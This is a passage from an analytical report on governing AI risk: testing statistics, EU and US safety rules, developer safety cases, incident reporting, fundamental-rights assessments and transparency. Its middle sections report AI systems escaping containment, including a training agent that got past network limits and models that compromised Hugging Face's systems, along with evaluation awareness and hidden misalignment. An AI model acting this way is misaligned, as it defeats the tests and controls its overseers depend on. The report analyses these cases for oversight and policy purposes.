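7. It keeps collecting information after the sale and acts on what it learns, which can mean returning to the second step.

The cycle is sensible, and a provider who followed it honestly would learn a lot. But every step after the first depends on criteria the provider wrote. CEN-CENELEC state in the document's scope that it requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

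Some invented figures show how much this leaves open. Suppose the software handles 500,000 calls a year, of which 10,000 are life-threatening. It marks 20 of those as routine, dispatchers catch 15 of the mistakes, and five people wait too long for an ambulance. Dispatchers working without the software would have missed 50. The software passes easily if the provider's criterion is that it must do better than dispatchers alone, but it fails if the criterion is at most one dangerous delay a year. Both criteria are objective, and a provider could defend either. Even the first is less straightforward than it looks, because the five people may not be among the 50, in which case they might have got an ambulance in time without the software.

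Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give a good reason for the omission, arguing that a standard for AI in general cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. They propose that the general standard specify the methods and evidence, and that separate documents set the thresholds for each sector. That seems right, but until someone writes such a document for emergency calls, an authority that objects to the provider's criterion has no agreed threshold to cite instead.

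### How many tests show that a failure is rare

Suppose the provider has decided that the software may mislabel at most 1 in 10,000 cardiac-arrest calls. It tests the software on *n* recorded calls and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

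(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. An ambulance service that receives 1,000 such calls a year would need 30 years to collect them.

Smaller tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 calls has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test calls without a failure. If one failure occurs, the provider needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

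The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the provider builds its 30,000 calls by rewording 300 originals a hundred times each, and the software tends to fail on all versions of a call or on none, the provider effectively has closer to 300 trials. The upper bound is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than the provider calculated.

A more serious problem is that test calls may differ from real ones. Suppose the software never fails on ordinary calls but mislabels 1 in 200 calls made through an interpreter. If only 30 of the 30,000 test calls (0.1%) use an interpreter, the software has an 86% chance of a perfect score. A holiday region where 5% of callers need an interpreter then buys the software. The failure rate there is 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the upper limit calculated from the test. That limit was calculated correctly, but for a different population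 of calls.

More trials of the same kind barely help with this. Bisconti and Galisai note that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that providers update their models often. Strictly, after each update the old trials are evidence about a different system. Attackers also look for inputs that make the system fail instead of drawing them at random. A provider can partly protect itself by testing groups of callers separately, oversampling difficult conditions and monitoring the system in use, but it has to guess which differences will matter.

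Other industries also can't test directly for very small risks. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, according to the rule of three, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead test the parts and argue from the design, for example that two independent systems are unlikely to fail together. This works because engineers understand fairly well how the parts fail. Bisconti and Galisai point out that for many AI systems, nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

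### Models without a single intended purpose

The whole cycle starts from a system's purpose, which general-purpose models, unlike the call-sorting software, don't have. The same model may answer a question about pasta and then look for security flaws in a bank's software. Its provider cannot draw a representative sample of uses, so it is unclear what the *n* in 3/*n* would count. There may also be no past frequency from which to estimate the probability of some of the worst outcomes, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* makes the more general point that AI risks depend on scale, technology and context, and even on the assessor's definition of risk.

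Developers and regulators have therefore shifted attention from uses to capabilities. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these requirements. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

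A signatory to the Code writes a safety and security framework and assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why the risk at a given tier would be acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The Code also asks signatories to allocate responsibility for these risks inside the company. As with prEN 18228, the company sets its own limits, but here it reports its reasoning to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office.

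Several developers had published frameworks of this kind before the Code existed. In these frameworks, developers promise to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, its Astra model was the first to meet it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. Reaching this level meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards for the release.

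OpenAI had already delayed some training while that designation was still a prospect. In August it disclosed that it had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). So these frameworks have some practical effect. Still, a capability threshold only determines when a developer must take more care, not whether the resulting safeguards are good enough.

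### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Narrower claims, and eventually evidence, support each claim in the argument. A safety case explains why the evidence matters, which a list of test results does not, so a critic can challenge a specific step in the reasoning.

Anthropic's reports on its own models come fairly close to this form. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It considered whether the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers did not intend, a problem known as *misalignment*. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report independently.

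Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support the second, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the finished models' alignment. Individually, these claims show only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

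Several moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but they support it much less if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. This could make both the earlier models and the current ones look better than they are. Anthropic list evaluation awareness as a limitation and say it may be more common than they believe. It is also the hardest version of the mismatch between tests and use, because the system itself can respond to the difference.

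In its reviews, METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found fault with the arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research and development. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them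 to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review, so the veto is a weak reason to doubt their criticisms. Their reason for agreeing is more worrying. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, the argument gets weaker with every more capable model, and the developer needs another argument before this one fails.

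METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use as a warning if informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

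OpenAI is more explicit that full safety cases are still an aspiration. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also acknowledged how hard it would be to make full safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

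OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November describes how a model is supposed to move through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, the company concedes that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mostly on containment and monitoring.

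An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well those two layers worked. An agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This response time is a good metric because it is clearly defined and obviously connected to safety, but it is measured only from the moment someone gives the order. A full safety case would also need evidence about how often monitoring misses the behaviour altogether.

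### Reporting incidents

Since tests cannot cover everything, developers and regulators have to learn from what goes wrong in use. The EU, California and New York all require incident reports, but they differ on which incidents must be reported. The table gives the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
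| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
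| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, when the duties for high-risk uses begin.

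Article 73 covers harm and infringements of rights that have already happened. It suits the call-sorting software, where a failure can kill one person at a time. California also counts some near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner.

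Under New York's shorter deadline, authorities learn of an incident while they might still be able to act on it, but the reports are less complete because three days is often too short to find out why a model did something. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the Code of Practice, would avoid most of this problem.

The best-known incident of 2026 doesn't clearly meet any of these definitions. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the incident probably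 falls outside Article 73. Under California's law, lawyers could argue about whether the model had deceived OpenAI or merely exploited weak controls, and whether the test was designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI published an account of the incident, but a reporting system shouldn't depend on the developer's willingness to do that.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

Developers know their models best, and the technology changes faster than legislation. A threshold that a parliament set in 2024 could easily be too strict for one model and useless for another by 2026. Bisconti and Galisai's objection to universal thresholds applies even more strongly to a model that people use in every sector. In August 2026, OpenAI paused training even though no law required it to.

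The main opposing argument is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people who would suffer from a disaster have no say in the decision. The developer can also rewrite a threshold that becomes inconvenient. In its August report, Anthropic says it had updated the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. An update may well be an improvement, such as a correction to a poorly defined threshold, but outsiders find it hard to distinguish that from a change made for the developer's convenience.

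The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a larger change, which drew more criticism. It dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of complaints, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying a model. Both men have a point. A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors, so a promise to stop regardless of what others do is hard to keep. But that is a better reason for a rule that binds all of them than for trusting each company's own threshold.

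Governments can set risk tiers themselves, as Canada has done since 2019 for automated decisions in its federal administration. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, officials answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the score places the project on one of four levels. The highest level requires outside review and a human override. But a questionnaire about benefits software does not test for hidden misalignment. No regulator yet has a well-founded number for that risk, and any regulator who wanted one would have to rely on developers' data and probably on their staff.

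Developers' expertise is a good reason to rely on them for metrics, test methods and estimates of how large a risk is, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept. Knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special authority over that choice. Developers could reasonably measure risks and propose limits, while a public authority sets the limits and checks the measurements. OpenAI asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how outside assessors have started working inside the company, which may make the measurements easier to check. Setting the limits is harder, because a government would have to say openly how large a chance of catastrophe it is prepared to accept.

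## Respect for fundamental rights

A fundamental right is a claim that each person has against a state or an organisation, and it does not lapse because many other people would benefit from ignoring it. When a government sets a safety limit, it decides how much risk the public should accept, but it cannot decide in the same way how many people may lose their privacy. In Europe, the main lists of fundamental rights are the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds 46 countries, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They cover private life, free expression, a fair trial and equal treatment, among others. Public authorities are bound by these rights directly, while companies are mostly bound through ordinary laws, such as those on data protection and employment.

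Software has no legal duties, so strictly speaking an AI system can't respect or violate a right, but the organisation using it can. A phone that recognises its owner's face and a police camera that identifies protesters could run the same model with the same error rate, but only the camera threatens anyone's freedom to protest. An assessor must therefore check who uses the system, on whom, under which law, and what recourse those people have. The system's design also matters, because the organisation can't explain or correct a result if the software doesn't allow it.

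### When a state may limit a right

Risks can be weighed against benefits, so a hospital may accept a small risk from a scanner because its patients gain more than they lose. Most rights can also be limited, as when a tax office looks at people's bank accounts, but whoever limits a right must show that the limitation passes a *proportionality test*. The limitation needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must be suitable for achieving that aim and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve it. It must also strike a fair balance between the aim and the interests of the people affected.

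A limitation on a right is unlawful if it fails any part of the proportionality test. Suppose a city saves €10 million a year by having software read residents' private messages. The savings might justify this in a cost-benefit analysis, but the practice fails the proportionality test if no law allows it, however much the city saves. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be limited at all.

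### The judgment against SyRI

The Hague District Court (2020) applied this test to SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies could ask a minister to link their files on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, education, pensions and health insurance.

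A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the linked files with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more for rarer ones. If someone scored above a cut-off, the agency decrypted their data and forwarded it to government inspectors. The inspectors' review could lead to a "risk report", which stayed in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, who usually found out only if an investigation followed.

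Several civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Two writers also sued, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, which was difficult because hardly anyone was informed of the processing.

The ECHR combines suitability, necessity and balance in the phrase "necessary in a democratic society". The table separates them and lists evidence that could help assess each one.

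| Step | Question | The court's answer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Is the law clear enough for people to foresee its effects? | Left open | The text of the law |
| Legitimate aim | Does the measure serve a purpose that the ECHR recognises? | Yes, the country's economic well-being | Estimates of the cost of fraud |
| Suitability | Can the measure help? | Yes | Fraud found, compared with random checks |
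| Necessity | Would something milder be enough? | The claimants had not shown that it would | Results of milder measures |
| Balance | Is the interference fair, given the aim and the safeguards? | No | Number of people affected, error rates, safeguards |

The court was lenient about suitability. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, and the court replied that the state did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. It relied on the amount of fraud, which the state put at €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. But the size of a problem isn't evidence that a particular tool reduces it. If random checks found fraud in 3% of cases and SyRI's reports found it in 4%, that gain would be a poor reason to link 17 kinds of personal data. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this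 part of the ruling somewhat disappointing, although the ECHR gives states some discretion here.

SyRI failed the balancing test mainly because outsiders couldn't check it. The state kept the risk model secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to it. As a result, the court could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, and people flagged in a risk report could hardly defend themselves. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and the court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants. Without the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this bias.

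No one independent had reviewed the projects beforehand either. Each agency decided whether its own data was necessary, and nobody had to consider the combined effect of linking all the files. The group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had done one general data protection assessment, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, but none for individual projects. As far as the court knew, there had been only five projects, so assessing each one would not have been much work.

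The court declared the rules on SyRI to have no binding effect, but it did not forbid governments to use risk profiles. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had exchanged a limited set of data under objective criteria. It also reached its decision without finding that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. A low error rate would therefore not have been enough to make the system lawful, especially if nobody outside the government could verify that rate.

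### Practices that the AI Act bans

Legislators can decide in advance that certain uses are never justified, or almost never. Article 5 of the AI Act does this. Its first eight bans cover:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation with similar effects;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
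- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

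The exceptions to the last ban cover searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority, which must find the use necessary and proportionate, the same legal test as in SyRI.

The 2026 amendment added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission counts them as a single ninth ban in its overview. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The other covers child sexual abuse material.

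Under these two prohibitions, a deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without significant technical modification, unless the generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions or changing the background of an existing intimate picture.

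Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers therefore still need tests. If 3,000 representative attempts to obtain a prohibited image all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, so a million similar attempts by users might produce up to 1,000 images. The regulation does not specify whether that is sufficiently low. Testing for child abuse material can also create it. The recitals address this by listing evaluation among the legitimate activities that a "without right" defence in national law can cover.

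Legislators applied the proportionality test to the new prohibitions because these limit free expression and the freedom to run a business. They argued that the rules protect other people's rights and are narrow enough, because they concern realistic images of identifiable people and require only reasonable safeguards from providers of general tools. This argument is convincing, but the legislators were judging their own work, and a court could disagree.

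A ban is useful because the provider cannot defend the product by citing its benefits. A "nudification" app is unlawful even if it is popular or only a small proportion of its users complain. But legislators can only ban practices they can describe fairly precisely, and SyRI would probably not have matched any of the descriptions above.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

For most high-risk uses, the Act relies on assessment instead. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. The rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems in critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life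 and health insurance.

A city council that uses software to rank job applicants therefore has to assess the effect on their rights. An ordinary private company using the same software to hire call-centre staff does not, although its applicants have just as much to lose. The distinction makes some sense because public bodies are directly bound by fundamental rights, but it leaves out a large share of the people affected by high-risk systems.

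The assessment must contain:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the categories of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

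The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The deployer can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but must update information that is no longer correct.

Article 27's list omits the proportionality test, so deployers need not assess whether a milder measure would work or whether the purpose justifies the interference. The article sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the system, and the authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. Deployers need not publish the full assessment, though public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database. Article 86 separately gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. Recital 96 suggests involving the people affected, as *Proposing PaFRIA* points out, but Article 27 does not require it. In *Towards a meaningful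 implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU also criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

A system like SyRI would be a good test of these rules. An agency using AI to decide whether people can keep their benefits would have to write an assessment that at least names the groups at risk and provides for complaints. But the agency would be judging its own project, which is one of the things the Dutch court objected to. And if SyRI really was a simple decision tree that followed rules written entirely by people, it might not have counted as an AI system under the Act.

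The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the AI Office's template for it is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on their own systems. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to them. Deployers will have to use the template once the AI Office has finished it.

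The civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published a five-phase method, mainly for public authorities, in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*. A deployer that wants to go beyond the questions in the official template can use it.

### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and oversees the ECHR. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty requires its parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to provide remedies for violations, and to manage risks. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

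The Convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party to the treaty can either apply the Convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the obligations when it signed, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU says it will apply the Convention to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty may add little for firms in the EU.

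The Convention is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member state. The Convention therefore can't enter into force before February 2027, and will probably take longer.

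HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is non-binding guidance, and parties to the Convention can use all of it, part of it or another method. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements. Suppose a city wants software that chooses which benefit claimants its inspectors should visit at home.

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The city first describes the system's purpose, its data, the people it may affect and who is responsible for what. It then looks for risk factors in three places: where it will apply the software (a neighbourhood with a history of biased enforcement), how the developer built it (training on old fraud cases) and how staff will use it (inspectors without training). Next, it maps the possible effects on specific rights and makes a first estimate of their severity and probability.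 Finally, *triage* determines how much further work the system needs, so that a harmless tool doesn't go through the full process.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The city talks to claimants and others who may know of harms that its own staff have missed.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It goes back over the possible harms in more detail, using what it has learned.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or reduce the harms, gives people access to remedies where appropriate, and reviews the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

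The method divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is the seriousness of the harm. Scope includes how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Reversibility is how far someone can undo it. The assessor considers these three factors and probability together for each possible harm separately.

In the city's case, wrongly stopping someone's benefits is high in scale because the person may not be able to pay rent. This would happen to perhaps 20 people a year. The city can repay the money but can't undo an eviction. Unnecessary home visits are less serious but might affect 2,000 people, and the city can't undo those either. A careful assessor could reasonably put the stopped payments first even though they affect a hundredth as many people. HUDERIA helps by making the reasons for that judgement visible, but two assessors could still weigh them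 differently.

### Does scoring rights as risks weaken them?

The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and several colleagues objected to this approach in their 2021 response to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They argued that the draft treated fundamental rights too much like interests to be balanced and risks to be managed, whereas the law protects them by requiring a justification for each interference.

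An average score can hide a severe violation of one right. Suppose an assessor rates a system's effect on ten rights from 1 (slight) to 5 (grave). The system severely invades privacy, scoring 5, but hardly affects the other nine rights, scoring 1 on each. The average is 1.4, which looks harmless. Multiplying probability by severity has a similar effect, because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). Averaging across people can also hide serious harm. If the city's software pays 20,000 claimants a day sooner and wrongly cuts off 20, the average claimant may be better off, but that does not justify the error to the 20 who were cut off.

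Some ways of scoring rights avoid some of these problems. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents a method for researchers who apply for EU funding, though it is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and never combines the ratings into a total. The privacy invasion in the example would therefore stay visible.

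Separate ratings do not solve the problem of averaging across people. Mantelero's ratings and HUDERIA's severity both consider how many people a harm could reach, so a grave harm to 20 people may be rated lower than the same harm to 2,000, although it is no less grave for each of the 20. Ratings also cannot replace the legal test, because an interference with privacy rated "low" is still unlawful if it has no legal basis. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* overview says triage helps people decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, including those to human rights. Weighing benefits against risks can be a useful preliminary step for a public authority, but it cannot settle the final decision.

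The objection is weaker when applied to weighing itself, because judges also weigh competing interests. The Hague court weighed society's interest in stopping fraud against the invasion of privacy, but the state had to justify using SyRI to a court that had no stake in it. In an assessment under Article 27, the organisation that wants to use the system does the weighing, so separate ratings and a careful method help only if that organisation is honest about the results.

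Supporters of assessments can reply that courts usually intervene late. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned in 2014 that it was hard to think of any personal data SyRI could not use, but the court's judgment came only in 2020. An assessment happens before the first use, when changing or abandoning a system is cheapest. It also leaves a document that a claimant or judge can challenge, and the Hague court held the lack of project assessments against the state. Even a biased assessment commits its author to claims that others can check if they can see it.

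There is little evidence about how well this works in practice. No deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27. The closest equivalent is the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR has required for high-risk processing since 2018 and which is also supposed to consider other rights. Rijo quotes Mantelero's finding that in practice "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". This suggests that organisations mostly assess what is on the form, which is a good reason for the form to list each right separately.

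A change made in 2026 lets deployers copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. This avoids duplicate work on privacy, but a deployer in a hurry may add little about other rights.

The market surveillance authorities will receive the results of the assessments, so they will be able to find out whether the assessments do any good. They could count how often an assessment led a deployer to change a system or decide not to use it. If that almost never happens in the first few hundred cases, the assessments are probably a formality.

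## Transparency

An AI system is transparent if people can find out what they need to know about it, which depends on who they are. Suppose a phone company uses a provider's AI software to decide which customers are creditworthy. A customer who is refused wants to know why. The phone company needs to know how far it can rely on the score, and an inspector needs test results and a description of the training data. Someone who contacts the company to complain may only want to know whether a machine is answering. A 400-page technical file would meet only the inspector's needs.

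### Four audiences

The OECD's transparency principle has four purposes: to give people a general understanding of what AI systems can and can't do, to make them aware when they are interacting with AI, to help them understand a result, and to enable them to challenge it. The AI Act divides similar duties among several articles, shown here as amended in 2026.

| Audience | What they learn | OECD purpose | AI Act | Applies from |
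|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | That they are dealing with AI or looking at artificial content | Awareness of interactions | Article 50 | August 2026 |
| The public | Roughly what data a general-purpose model was trained on | General understanding | Article 53(1)(d) | August 2025 |
| Deployers | How to use a high-risk system, and where it fails | General understanding | Article 13 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
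| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | What the model can and can't do | General understanding | Article 53(1)(b) | August 2025 |
| Regulators | The technical file | None of the four | Articles 11 and 53(1)(a) | As for Articles 13 and 53 |
| Affected people | Why a decision went as it did | Understanding and challenging a result | Article 86 | August 2026, with little effect so far |

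Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are talking to an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also disclose AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must get this information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the system or content. (Providers must separately mark synthetic content in a form that machines can read.)

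The chatbot rule does not cover a credit score calculated in the background, because the customer never interacts with the scoring system. Article 26, in its 2024 wording, fills this gap for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by requiring deployers to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that deployers can understand. They must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Some of the most useful items are conditional. The instructions must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable".

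The file that Article 11 requires for regulators must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider writes it before the system goes on sale, keeps it up to date and stores it for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and since the 2026 amendment somewhat larger companies can too. Regulators see far more than any other audience, but they must keep most of it confidential.

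An inspector can check most of these duties with controls, for instance by looking for an accuracy figure in the instructions, but needs a test to find out whether the audience understands the information. The inspector could ask 20 of the phone company's employees what a score of 550 means and what they should do if a customer disputes it.

### Disclosure, explainability and interpretability

Transparency can mean three different things. *Disclosure* is telling people facts about a system, such as its error rate. *Explainability* is being able to say why the system produced a particular output. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people understand the mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. Many researchers use the last two terms interchangeably. Article 13 uses "interpret" in a weaker sense when it requires that deployers be able to interpret an output and use it appropriately.

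A system can have one of these properties without the others. The Dutch state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, which would make it highly interpretable, but disclosed almost nothing about it. A company can publish all the parameters of a large neural network without anyone understanding how the network works.

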